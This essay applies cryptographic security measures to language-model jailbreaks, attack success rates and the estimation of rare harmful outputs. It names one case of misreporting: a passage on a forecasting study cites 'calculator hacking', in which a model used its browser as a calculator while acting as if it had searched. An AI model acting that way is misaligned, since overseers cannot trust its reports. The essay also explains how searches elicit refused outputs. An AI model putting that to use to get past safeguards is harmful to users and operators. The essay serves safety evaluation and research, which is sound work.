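# Rare harmful outputs and attackers who search for them: measuring language model security by the work an attack takes

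## How cryptography measures security, and how a language model comes to produce a rare output

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Developers train the models behind chat services to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon, and the training usually works. A user with no bad intent may still get a harmful answer by chance, or someone may search for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. Some people search by hand, while others use automated red-teaming, in which software, often another language model, searches for inputs that make the target fail.

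Researchers usually report the result of such a search as the percentage of harmful requests that the model ended up answering. Cryptography, the study of codes and how to break them, has long measured security by the work an attacker must do. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that the percentage leaves this work out. They imagine one model that writes a defamatory article on the first attempt and another that writes it only on the tenth. Both score 100 per cent if the tester allows ten attempts.

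### What a cryptographic security claim contains

"This cipher is secure" is shorthand for the claim that a particular kind of adversary has at most a stated chance of success. The full claim must specify what the adversary can see and do, the limit on its resources, and what counts as success.

Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, write security claims as games between an adversary, which is an algorithm, and a challenger. In the standard game for encryption, the adversary picks two messages of equal length. The challenger encrypts one of them under a secret key and returns the result, and the adversary outputs 0 or 1 to guess which message was encrypted. Pr[W₀] is the probability that it outputs 1 when the first message was encrypted, and Pr[W₁] is the probability that it outputs 1 when the second was. The adversary's advantage is |Pr[W₀] − Pr[W₁]|, which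 is 0 if it guesses by flipping a coin and 1 if it always guesses correctly. The bar for success is deliberately low. The adversary only has to tell the two messages apart a little better than chance, without having to read the message or find the key. It also knows everything about the scheme except the key, including how it works and which settings the defender chose.

Boneh and Shoup suggest that a determined, patient and well-funded attacker could run at most about 10,000 computers for ten years. At 2.5 billion processor cycles a second per computer, that is roughly 2⁷³ cycles.

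The attacker's level of access matters just as much for language models. With black-box access, an attacker can send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of a chat service can. With white-box access, the attacker also has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and can compute how a small change to the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. Some services provide an intermediate level of access by returning the probabilities the model assigned to words along with its text.

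### Security parameters and negligible chances

In 1955 the mathematician John Nash wrote letters to the US National Security Agency, classified until 2012, about how to judge ciphers. He observed that an enemy can always try every key, so a cipher should be judged by how fast the work of finding the key grows with the key's length. Rosulek (2021), in *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*, quotes the letters as an early statement of the modern view that a cipher can be secure even if an attack is possible, as long as the attack takes more computation than anyone can carry out.

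The defender sets a security parameter, usually written λ. In the simplest case it is the key length in bits. One more bit barely changes the time it takes to encrypt a message, but it doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Larger settings mean longer keys and slower encryption for honest users, which is why Boneh and Shoup compare the parameter to a dial, but the attacker's work grows far faster than the user's.

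The work factor is the effort, in operations, money or time, that the best known attack needs. A scheme has n bits of security if that attack takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. The work factor can fall when somebody finds a better attack. SHA-1 condenses any file to a 160-bit fingerprint, and a generic search for two files with the same fingerprint should take about 2⁸⁰ evaluations. In 2017 researchers found such a pair with about 2⁶³ evaluations. Rosulek cites an estimate that the same computation on rented machines would have cost between $110,000 and $560,000.

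Now take a random 128-bit key and an attacker who can do no better than guess. One guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, about 3 in 10³⁹. After 2⁸⁰ different guesses the attacker has covered 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so the chance of having hit the right one is

2⁸⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸,

or about 1 in 280 trillion. Rosulek works out from Amazon's cloud prices of October 2018 that one processor cycle costs about 2⁻⁴⁸ dollars. Even at one cycle per guess (a real guess takes many more), the attacker would have spent some $4.3 billion on that chance.

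The example covers a single key length. To describe all key lengths at once, cryptographers call a function negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial in the security parameter n. In symbols, f is negligible if for every c > 0 there is some n₀ such that |f(n)| < 1/nᶜ for all n ≥ n₀. The function 2⁻ⁿ is negligible. Boneh and Shoup give 1/n¹⁰⁰ as an example of a function that is not, although its values are extremely small for any practical n. An attacker who succeeds with that probability on each independent try needs n¹⁰⁰ tries on average, which is a polynomial number.

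This definition is useful because a negligible chance of success stays negligible over any polynomial number of tries. Suppose each try succeeds with probability f(n), where f is negligible, and the attacker makes q(n) tries, where q is a polynomial. The chance that at least one try works is at most the sum of the separate chances, q(n)·f(n). For some fixed d, q(n) is smaller than nᵈ once n is large enough. For any c, f(n) is eventually below 1/nᶜ⁺ᵈ, so q(n)·f(n) is eventually below 1/nᶜ. Since this holds for every c, q(n)·f(n) is also negligible.

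### Asymptotic and concrete security

That argument is asymptotic, so it describes what happens as the security parameter λ grows without limit and gives no number for any particular key. One of Rosulek's polynomial attackers makes λ⁴² guesses, and the bound on its success, λ⁴²/2^λ, goes to zero as λ grows. But at λ = 128, a key length people actually use, this attacker may make 128⁴² = 2²⁹⁴ guesses, far more than the 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so the bound is worthless. At λ = 512 the bound is excellent, at 2³⁷⁸/2⁵¹² = 2⁻¹³⁴.

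Concrete security gives specific numbers for a fixed key length. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013) gives the usual definition of a scheme's insecurity as the highest success probability that any attack can reach using at most C resources. A claim might read "no attack of 2¹²⁰ steps has an advantage above 2⁻⁴⁰". (A machine running 2⁶⁰ steps a second since the Big Bang would not yet have run 2¹²⁰ steps.) The extra precision can change which scheme looks better. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, compared four definitions of secure encryption that are equivalent if one ignores polynomial factors, and found that some are stronger than others once one counts the exact loss in converting between them.

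The concrete definition takes a maximum over every possible attack, including attacks nobody has thought of, and nobody knows how to compute that maximum for a real cipher. For AES, the standard cipher, cryptographers conjecture a value based on years of failed attempts to break it. They then prove that a protocol built on AES is secure if AES is. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* explains that this lets analysts concentrate on one cipher instead of hundreds of protocols.

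Standards bodies base their advice on these conjectures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) matches key lengths to bits of security in its *Recommendation for Key Management*. The figures below come from the fifth revision, published in 2020.

| Bits of security | Symmetric cipher | RSA key (bits) | Elliptic-curve key (bits) | Status for protecting new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
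| 80 or less | Two-key Triple DES | 1,024 | 160–223 | Disallowed |
| 112 | Three-key Triple DES (itself disallowed after 2023) | 2,048 | 224–255 | Acceptable through 2030 |
| 128 | AES-128 | 3,072 | 256–383 | Acceptable |
| 192 | AES-192 | 7,680 | 384–511 | Acceptable |
| 256 | AES-256 | 15,360 | 512 or more | Acceptable |

The RSA column shows that a key's length can differ greatly from the bits of security it provides. RSA is a public-key system that an attacker can break by factoring a large number, which is much faster than trying every key. Going from 128 to 256 bits of security therefore requires a key five times as long. NIST also warns that its estimates assume currently known methods and that a new attack could leave some algorithms completely insecure.

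NIST's *Key Management Guidelines* list the sixth revision of *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) as a draft. In it, Barker and Barker write that advances in code-breaking and the prospect of quantum computers have called into question the use of a single number to measure security. They introduce five categories, each of which describes an attack that the adversary lacks the resources to carry out. The lowest is a key search on a cipher with a 128-bit key. RSA falls below this category because a quantum computer could break it with comparatively few resources. A security figure therefore means little unless the adversary is specified. For example, a 3,072-bit RSA key has 128 bits of security against an attacker with ordinary computers but far fewer against one with a large quantum computer.

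### Why a model that refuses may still answer

A language model builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it converts the scores to probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, token i has probability

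exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token, so the same input should give the same reply.

Because an exponential is never exactly zero, every token has some chance of being drawn at any temperature above zero. So does every finite text, since its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The exception is when operators discard the least likely tokens before the draw, which rules some texts out. A refusal is the most likely reply to a harmful request, but usually not the only possible one. Suppose a reply can begin in only two ways, refusing or complying, and the refusing start scores 10 points higher. The complying start then comes up about 45 times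 in a million at T = 1, about twice in a billion at T = 0.5, and about seven times in a thousand at T = 2. Each later token depends on the text so far, so one unlikely draw near the beginning can change the rest of the reply.

These small chances show up in real models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sampled replies to each query and found that many queries produced the unwanted behaviour with a probability above zero but below 1 in 100. Some of these queries were jailbreak attempts that would have looked like failures in a single test, since most of the replies were refusals.

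Refusal training changes the scores. Developers show the model examples of declined requests, or reward it for declining, and adjust the weights until refusals become more probable on requests of that type. This lowers the chance of a harmful answer, but not to zero, and later training can raise it again. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, at successive stages of its training. They ran three attacks on 200 harmful requests, allowing each attack ten queries per request, and recorded the share of requests on which each attack succeeded.

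| Stage of training | White-box attack using the weights | Black-box attack that revises after each reply | Black-box attack from stock templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of example replies | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The model was hardest to break after it had learned from example replies, and the two later stages removed much of that protection. These results come from one small model, and another language model judged whether the attacks succeeded, so the exact percentages are only a rough guide. The white-box attack ran for ten steps, which is short for an attack of that type, so its results don't show that access to the weights is a handicap.

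A safety classifier is a separate model, or a probe that reads the main model's internal state, that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it flags. It does not change the main model's probabilities. If the model answers input x harmfully with probability p(x), and the classifier misses a share m(x) of those harmful answers, the user receives one with probability p(x)·m(x). With p = 1 in 1,000 and m = 1 in 100, that is 1 in 100,000. This calculation requires the miss rate on that particular input, but a developer normally knows only an average over some test set, which may be much too low for an unusual input. A classifier with a fixed threshold that screens only the input will either block a given x every time or let it through every time, so m(x) is 0 or 1.

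### Elicitation probability, natural probability and ASR@N

Jones and colleagues call the chance that one fixed input yields the unwanted behaviour, when the model is sampled once, its elicitation probability. Let B(o) be 1 if an output o is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Then

p(x) = Pr[B(o) = 1], where o is one output sampled from the model on input x.

If a classifier stands between the model and the user, o is whatever reaches the user. One way to measure p(x) is to sample many times and count, but an output with a probability of one in a million takes about a million samples to appear even once. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead used quantities that can be computed in a single pass through the model, such as the probability of one particular harmful text. This takes little compute, but it leaves out every other wording of the same answer.

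Natural probability is the average of the elicitation probability over ordinary use, the distribution of inputs that users send when nobody is trying to make the model misbehave. With D(x) as the share of ordinary use that input x makes up,

P_nat = Σₓ D(x)·p(x).

A service that handles a billion such inputs a day at a natural probability of 10⁻⁶ should expect about a thousand harmful outputs daily. The same average could come from a few inputs that nearly always produce a harmful output or from a great many that rarely do.

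The attack success rate at N, written ASR@N, describes a search. Take M harmful requests, allow N attempts at each, and count the requests for which at least one attempt succeeds:

ASR@N = (requests with at least one success in N attempts) / M.

If the attempts on request j are N independent samples from one fixed input with elicitation probability pⱼ, the expected value is

(1/M) Σⱼ [1 − (1 − pⱼ)ᴺ].

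Suppose two requests have elicitation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001. The expected ASR@1 is about 25 per cent and the expected ASR@10 about 50 per cent, because ten attempts almost always succeed on the easy request and hardly ever on the hard one. The percentages for Tulu 3 are also ASR@10 values. The attacker in that case changed the input between attempts, so the counting rule still applies, but the formula does not because it assumes a fixed pⱼ.

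A probability p can be written in bits as −log₂ p, so one in a million (10⁻⁶) is about 20 bits and one in a billion (10⁻⁹) is about 30. Rosulek compares 2⁻²⁰ to the probability of a royal flush in five-card poker. Bits are a convenient unit of rarity, but they should not be confused with bits of security, which count an attacker's work. A natural probability comes from ordinary use, with no attacker or budget. The cryptographic term "negligible" doesn't apply to 10⁻⁹ either, because it describes how a function shrinks as a parameter grows, and 10⁻⁹ is a single number.

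## Why a small probability in ordinary use does not limit an attacker

Natural probability is an average over ordinary use, but an attacker chooses the input. The success of an attack therefore depends on the highest elicitation probability p(x) among the inputs the attacker can find.

Engineers met the same problem long before language models, in the checksums that protect data on a noisy line. With the CRC-32 checksum, the sender uses a fixed function to compute a 32-bit number from the message and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the two numbers differ. If noise thoroughly scrambles a message, the damaged version passes by luck about once in 2³² (4.3 billion) times, which is reasonable protection if noise is the only concern.

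Someone who wants to alter the message has no need of luck. CRC-32 involves no secret, so anyone can change the text, recompute the checksum and attach the new one. Encrypting the message and its checksum together sounds like a fix, and the designers of WEP, the original security system for Wi-Fi, did exactly that. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner (2001), in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, showed that an attacker could still change messages in transit. WEP combines the text bit by bit with a secret stream of bits, using the operation exclusive-or (⊕), so flipping a bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the decrypted text. The checksum is also predictable under such changes. If c(M) is the checksum of message M and D marks the bits to flip, then, apart from a constant that anyone can compute,

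c(M ⊕ D) = c(M) ⊕ c(D).

The attacker can therefore work out which checksum bits to flip to match any chosen change, without having the key or reading M. Some manufacturers sold a version of WEP with a 104-bit key, which is far too long to guess, but the longer key didn't prevent this attack because the attack doesn't involve the key.

A message authentication code does the checksum's job with a secret key. According to IETF's *RFC 4493*, which specifies one such code, a checksum detects only accidental changes, while the code is designed to detect deliberate ones. Someone without the key cannot compute the code for an altered message and has to guess it. If a designer keeps only 32 bits of the code, random damage gets through about once in 2³² times, as with CRC-32. A single forgery has about the same chance of getting through, however carefully the forger picks the message, provided nobody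 has broken the underlying cipher. The two methods therefore have the same average failure rate, but only the authentication code keeps that rate in the worst case.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Anderson and Needham (1995), in *Programming Satan's Computer*, gave the contrast between accidental faults and deliberate attacks its best-known name. The paper is about protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify each other and agree on keys. Ordinary engineers program Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident. Protocol designers program Satan's computer, because they have to assume that an enemy controls the network and can make it give wrong answers at the worst possible moment.

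A British bank wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip. But nothing tied the PIN to the account number on the same strip. A thief with a card-encoding machine put other people's account numbers on his own card and withdrew their money with his own PIN. A worn or dirty strip would hardly ever turn one valid account number into another, so years of normal service could have passed without exposing the flaw.

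Experts can miss such flaws even in a protocol of only a handful of messages. Anderson and Needham report that a serious flaw in one such protocol, by Denning and Sacco, went unnoticed for twelve years, and that a flaw in another, which Needham himself had published with Michael Schroeder, went unnoticed for seventeen. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, notes that random faults happen at arbitrary times, whereas an adversary repeatedly causes them at the worst moment.

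*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a numerical example. Suppose a system accepts one-kilobyte inputs, of which there are about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A random input is then bad with probability 10⁻²³⁰⁰, and trying a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the system may still find one. This probability corresponds to about 7,600 bits, compared with 256 for the highest security level in NIST's table of key lengths, but that rarity provides no security unless bad inputs are also hard for an attacker to find.

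Yudkowsky took the term "security mindset" from Bruce Schneier, whose essay *The Security Mindset* opens with a toy ant farm that comes with a card for ordering the ants by post. Schneier's reaction was that the company will send live ants to anyone you name. Yudkowsky separates this habit of imagining attacks from a deeper skill, making a system's safety depend on fewer assumptions. A programmer who hides the password file assumes that no intruder will find it. Storing only a one-way hash of each password removes the need for that assumption. A developer who relies on the low natural probability of a harmful output likewise assumes that inputs will keep arriving as they do in ordinary use.

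Testing tends not to challenge this assumption. In the follow-up, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky describes companies that fix every bug common enough to trouble a significant share of users and then ship the product. The remaining holes appear only when somebody looks for them. He adds that shipping at that point can be sensible for software that handles no money, holds no valuable data and can't hurt anyone.

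### Two models with the same natural probability

Two imaginary language models each have a natural probability of 10⁻⁶. In the flat model, every input has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶. In the spiked model, one ordinary input in a million yields a harmful output every time and the rest never do.

A developer tests both models on inputs drawn at random from ordinary use, sampling one reply to each. Each model fails a given test with probability 10⁻⁶, so for either one the developer has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failure in the first million tests. No number of these tests can tell the models apart. The developer could tell them apart almost at once by resending an input that caused a failure, since the spiked model would fail again and the flat model almost certainly wouldn't.

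The expected number of attempts before an attacker gets the first harmful output differs greatly between models, as the table shows.

| What the attacker knows | Flat model | Spiked model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so draws inputs from ordinary use | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All the bad inputs lie in a class that makes up 1 in 10,000 ordinary inputs | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| One bad input | 1,000,000 | 1 |

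The figure of 100 comes from dividing 10⁻⁶, the share of ordinary use that is bad, by 10⁻⁴, the share that falls in the class, which means one input in 100 within the class is bad. The search starts at about 20 bits of work and drops by one bit each time the attacker rules out half the remaining inputs without losing the bad ones. Knowing how to narrow the search doesn't help against the flat model, where the attacker can only keep sampling. Real attackers also learn from the model's replies and share working inputs with each other, which moves them down the table.

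A low natural probability limits how common bad inputs are, but it does not determine how easy they are to find. The share of ordinary inputs with an elicitation probability of at least t cannot exceed P_nat/t, because otherwise those inputs alone would push the average above P_nat. At P_nat = 10⁻⁶, at most one ordinary input in 500,000 can yield a harmful output half the time or more.

There is a bound for individual inputs too. Input x contributes D(x)·p(x) to the average, where D(x) is its share of ordinary use, so

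p(x) ≤ P_nat / D(x).

Suppose the probability of a harmful output in ordinary use is one in a million. If an input x makes up a thousandth of ordinary use, the probability that x elicits the harmful output is at most one in a thousand. If x makes up 10⁻³⁰ of ordinary use, the same calculation gives a bound of 10²⁴, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Most long texts are at least this rare. An input that ordinary users never send could elicit the harmful output every time, even if the probability of that output in ordinary use were exactly zero.

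An attacker who draws inputs from a different distribution A succeeds on each attempt with probability Σₓ A(x)·p(x). The attacker does best by always using the input with the highest p(x). *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes jailbreaks as a shift in the input distribution that makes rare inputs much more likely. Wu and Hilton studied small models at a temperature of zero, where elicitation probability can only be 0 or 1. In that setting, a flat model cannot have a natural probability of 10⁻⁶, and any natural probability above zero means that some input produces the harmful output every time.

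*Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) illustrates the general point with random numbers. A number drawn from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000. (Garrabrant's figure is twice that, which would be right if values below −4 also counted.) The largest of 100,000 such numbers exceeds 4 about 96 per cent of the time. Garrabrant stresses that the search need not be hostile. Users who keep rewording a refused question until the model answers are also selecting for unusual inputs, even if they are only impatient.

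### A theorem about rare behaviour

The spiked model is invented, which leaves open whether a real model must contain inputs of this sort. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that it must, under assumptions that they state precisely. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is a harmful component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the harmful component before anyone has typed anything. One can picture the components as the habits a model picked up from different parts of its training text. A prompt changes their weights by Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds of the harmful component against the well-behaved one are

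[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

Text that is much more typical of P₋ than of P₊ therefore raises the odds. The key assumption is that text drawn from P₋ stays distinguishable from P₊ however long it gets, with each further sentence adding on average more than some fixed β > 0 to the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s). After n sentences the odds are roughly α·exp(βn), which passes 1 when n is about ln(1/α)/β.

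To state the result exactly, Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that the harmful component's expected score is at most some negative number γ after any prompt whatever. Then for every ε > 0 there is a prompt of

(1/β)·[ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

sentences after which the whole model's expected score is below γ + ε.

Suppose β = 5, so that each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. With α = 10⁻⁶, four sentences bring the odds to roughly 485 to 1 in favour of the harmful component. With α = 10⁻⁹, four sentences bring them only to about 1 to 2, and a fifth brings them to 72 to 1. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3.5 sentences at α = 10⁻⁶ and 4.9 at α = 10⁻⁹, so an attacker needs less than one and a half more sentences when the harmful component is a thousand times rarer.

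The weight α differs from natural probability, which is an average over the prompts users actually send. A small natural probability may be a sign of a small α, but neither determines the other.

Wolf and colleagues estimated α and β for Llama models on two behaviours, agreeableness and hostility to immigration. They found ln(1/α) between 18 and 30, or α between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹³, and β between 5 and 20 per sentence. Nobody can extract the true harmful component from a model, so they used a copy of the model fine-tuned to show the unwanted behaviour as a stand-in. In their test on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model trained to be safe, the model showed the unwanted behaviour after about three sentences of text from the stand-in, close to what the fitted values predicted. This is decent evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence for the particular values of α, which come from fitting a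 line to an upper bound that may not be tight.

In the same experiments, β was about five times smaller for the model before safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out with a prompt. If they are right, a model's average behaviour could improve while the model became easier to attack. For example, if training cut α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹, ln(1/α) would triple. If β rose fivefold at the same time, the main term in the length of the prompt would fall by 40 per cent, even though the harmful component had become a million times rarer.

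They also consider a developer who generates n replies to every prompt and returns the best-behaved one. This adds ln n to the terms in the bracket. With n = 1,000 and β = 5, the developer does a thousand times the work for each reply returned, and the attacker's prompt grows by about 1.4 sentences.

Some of the assumptions are mild, since any distribution can be split into two parts and the prompt only has to fit within the length the model accepts. A much more demanding assumption is that the harmful component stays harmful after every possible prompt, including one that asks it to stop. Assuming a constant β is also a strong condition, because two styles of text could become harder to tell apart as the text goes on, and the prompt length might then no longer grow with the logarithm of 1/α. (Wolf and colleagues treat one such case, a slow decline, separately.) The score applies to the next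 sentence, so the theorem as stated covers a rude or bigoted remark better than a long technical answer in which every step has to be right. The theorem also doesn't cover safety classifiers, which could block the prompt or the reply.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem bounds the length of a prompt but not the work needed to find it. A 128-bit key certainly exists and is only 16 bytes long, but finding it takes too much work. Four sentences of 20 tokens each, from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, allow about 10³⁷⁶ different strings, so blind search would be hopeless.

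Wolf and colleagues partly close this gap. They prove, with a further assumption about how much the log-ratio varies, that most sufficiently long texts drawn from P₋ will work. With the values they measured for agreeableness, nine in ten such texts would succeed if they were longer than five sentences. An attacker who can sample from the harmful component, or from a good imitation of it, hardly has to search. Real attackers cannot access the component itself, and the experiment needed a fine-tuned copy of the target model. For a closed model, an attacker would have to use an imitation built from something else, and the theorem does not quantify how much worse that would be.

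### What an attacker needs

The argument that an attack can take little work even when the average probability of a harmful output is small depends on four premises, any of which can be false: some input has a high elicitation probability, the attacker can send that input, the attacker can recognise success, and each attempt takes little work.

No search can find an input that doesn't exist. Garrabrant's post opens with a puzzle that illustrates this. The number 82,000 contains only 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. Nobody knows a larger number that also does so in base 6, and a rough probability argument suggests that there is none. One reviewer objected that the example counts against Garrabrant's thesis, because even a superintelligence can't find such a number if there is none. The reviewer is right, and a flat language model would be safe from search for the same reason. But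 real models don't seem to be flat. Attacks on Tulu 3 after its last stage of training succeeded within ten queries on more than half of the harmful requests, which would be very unlikely if every input had a tiny elicitation probability.

The kind of access determines whether an attacker can send the bad input. A chat service usually puts its own instructions before the user's text, so the user controls only part of what the model reads. Wolf and colleagues show that this preset text adds to the length of the prompt an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to its own length. In their experiment, a standard set of safety instructions delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence. Limiting message length could help, but a limit strict enough to block five-sentence messages would also block many honest users.

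It is easy to underestimate an attacker's access. Needham and Schroeder's 1978 paper, quoted in Paulson's *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (2022), assumed that an intruder could read, alter and replay every message on the network, and called this extreme view "the only safe one". But the attack that surfaced seventeen years later required an intruder who was also a legitimate user of the system, which they had not allowed for. Paulson recalls that Needham was annoyed to see this counted as a flaw. For a chat service, it is right to assume that an attacker may also be a legitimate user, since anybody can open an account.

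Borisov and colleagues warned against a similar mistake with WEP, dismissing attacks because they needed special radio equipment. They eavesdropped with ordinary Wi-Fi cards by changing the driver settings. Modifying a card to inject traffic as well looked harder, but they pointed out that one person could do the work once and post the result online.

Someone attacking a cipher can easily tell when they have found the right key. If they know a little of the original message, they decrypt with each key and check whether the known words appear. Some harmful outputs are just as easy to check. Anyone can tell whether a model has written an insulting article, and a programmer can run a piece of code to see whether it works. But a novice who asks for a difficult technical procedure can see only that the model has stopped refusing, because they don't know enough to judge whether the answer is correct.

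Repetition may achieve very little for an attacker who cannot tell which answers are right. Suppose each answer is right with probability 1 in 100. Among 100 independent answers, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is right. An expert would pick it out, but a novice who picks one at random has the same 1 per cent chance of being right as after a single attempt. The novice could instead test the answers in the real world, but if each test takes a week, the search would take nearly two years on average, even if the answers are free.

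A novice who can't recognise a correct answer can sometimes still find one. If correct answers agree and wrong ones differ from one another, the novice can ask many times and take the most common answer. With 10 per cent of answers correct and no particular mistake making up more than 1 per cent, a few hundred answers would normally be enough. This method fails if the model tends to repeat the same mistake. The novice could also ask an expert or a second model to judge the answers, but the judge would have to be competent and willing to help.

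Published ASR@N figures describe an attacker who can recognise a success at least as well as the researchers' evaluator. It is reasonable to assume this when refusal is the only obstacle, but when the attacker has to tell good advice from bad, ASR@N overstates what a novice would get from the same N attempts.

Finally, attempts have to be cheap. A million attempts is very little work by the standards of cryptography. If each attempt on the flat model cost a tenth of a cent, one harmful output would cost $1,000 on average. If each attempt cost $100, because the service closed the account after every suspicious message and opening a new one was expensive, the average would be $100 million, even though the model's probabilities were the same.

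Banks have protected PINs for decades by limiting the number of guesses. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, about 13 bits, and a computer could try them all in an instant. But if the PIN was chosen at random, a cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong guesses leaves a thief with a 3 in 10,000 chance. The limit works because the bank can tell for certain when a guess is wrong and which card it belongs to. The operator of a chat service has to judge whether an odd message was an attack and whether it came from the same person as the last one.

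## Estimating how often harmful outputs occur in ordinary use

Limits on attackers don't prevent harmful outputs that occur by chance. If a service answers a billion queries a day, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful output, the operator should expect an average of one a day even without an attacker. The chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), about 63 per cent, and over a week it is 99.9 per cent. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people already query language models billions of times a day. A developer who wants to know the rate before release has to estimate the probability of outputs that may be too rare to observe in testing.

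### What a clean test shows

Suppose a developer draws n queries from ordinary use, samples one reply to each, and finds nothing harmful. If the natural probability of a harmful output is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This is about 5 per cent when p = 3/n, so the developer can rule out rates above 3/n with 95 per cent confidence but learns almost nothing about rates below 1/n. After a million harmless replies, the rate could still be three in a million, which would mean 3,000 harmful outputs a day at a billion queries a day. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁹ would take three billion harmless replies.

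Wu and Hilton point out that a sample with no harmful outputs cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. At a billion queries a day, a harmful output would occur on average every ten days at the first probability and every 270 million years at the second.

Grading errors matter more as harmful outputs get rarer. If one reply in a billion is harmful and an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, the developer gets 10,000 false alarms for every harmful reply.

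Direct sampling works fairly well for failures that are not so rare. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the opening parts of real ChatGPT conversations, generated the next reply with an unreleased model, and used another model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they graded real traffic the same way and compared the rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

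The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their test set-up and the live service. They also found that assuming the previous model's rates did about as well overall as the simulation, because many rates had hardly changed. The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed, and came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate moved by at least half.

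However, the method is likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of turning up in a simulation of one million.

### Low probability estimation

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, set out the general problem in 2024 under the name low probability estimation. Given a distribution D over inputs, a model M and a yes-or-no property C of the output, the task is to estimate

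Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is drawn from D,

with far fewer runs of the model than it would take to see the event happen.

Wu and Hilton tested four methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers (large models have dozens). The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, in which each token is drawn independently. The "behaviour" was the model giving one particular token, the target, the highest score as the next token. To get the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. With that budget, plain sampling would usually not produce the target even once.

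Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution Q that makes the rare event common, then corrects for having done so. The correction follows from the formula for natural probability:

P_nat = Σₓ D(x)·p(x) = Σₓ Q(x)·[D(x)/Q(x)]·p(x).

Each harmful result found under Q is therefore weighted by D(x)/Q(x). Suppose one ordinary input in a million causes a harmful output, and Q makes every such input 100,000 times more common, so that they make up one in ten inputs. A thousand samples from Q contain about 100 of them, each with a weight of 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶, which matches the true rate.

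The hard part is choosing Q, which requires knowing roughly where the bad inputs are. Wu and Hilton used the model's weights to work out which tokens raise the target's score. One version of their method treats each position in the input separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. It did better on the larger models, and it proposes changes in the same way as a known white-box jailbreak method. Wu and Hilton observe that any red-teaming method can be turned into an estimator this way, provided one can compute the ratio D(x)/Q(x). If the search misses a whole class of bad inputs, though, the estimate leaves them out too.

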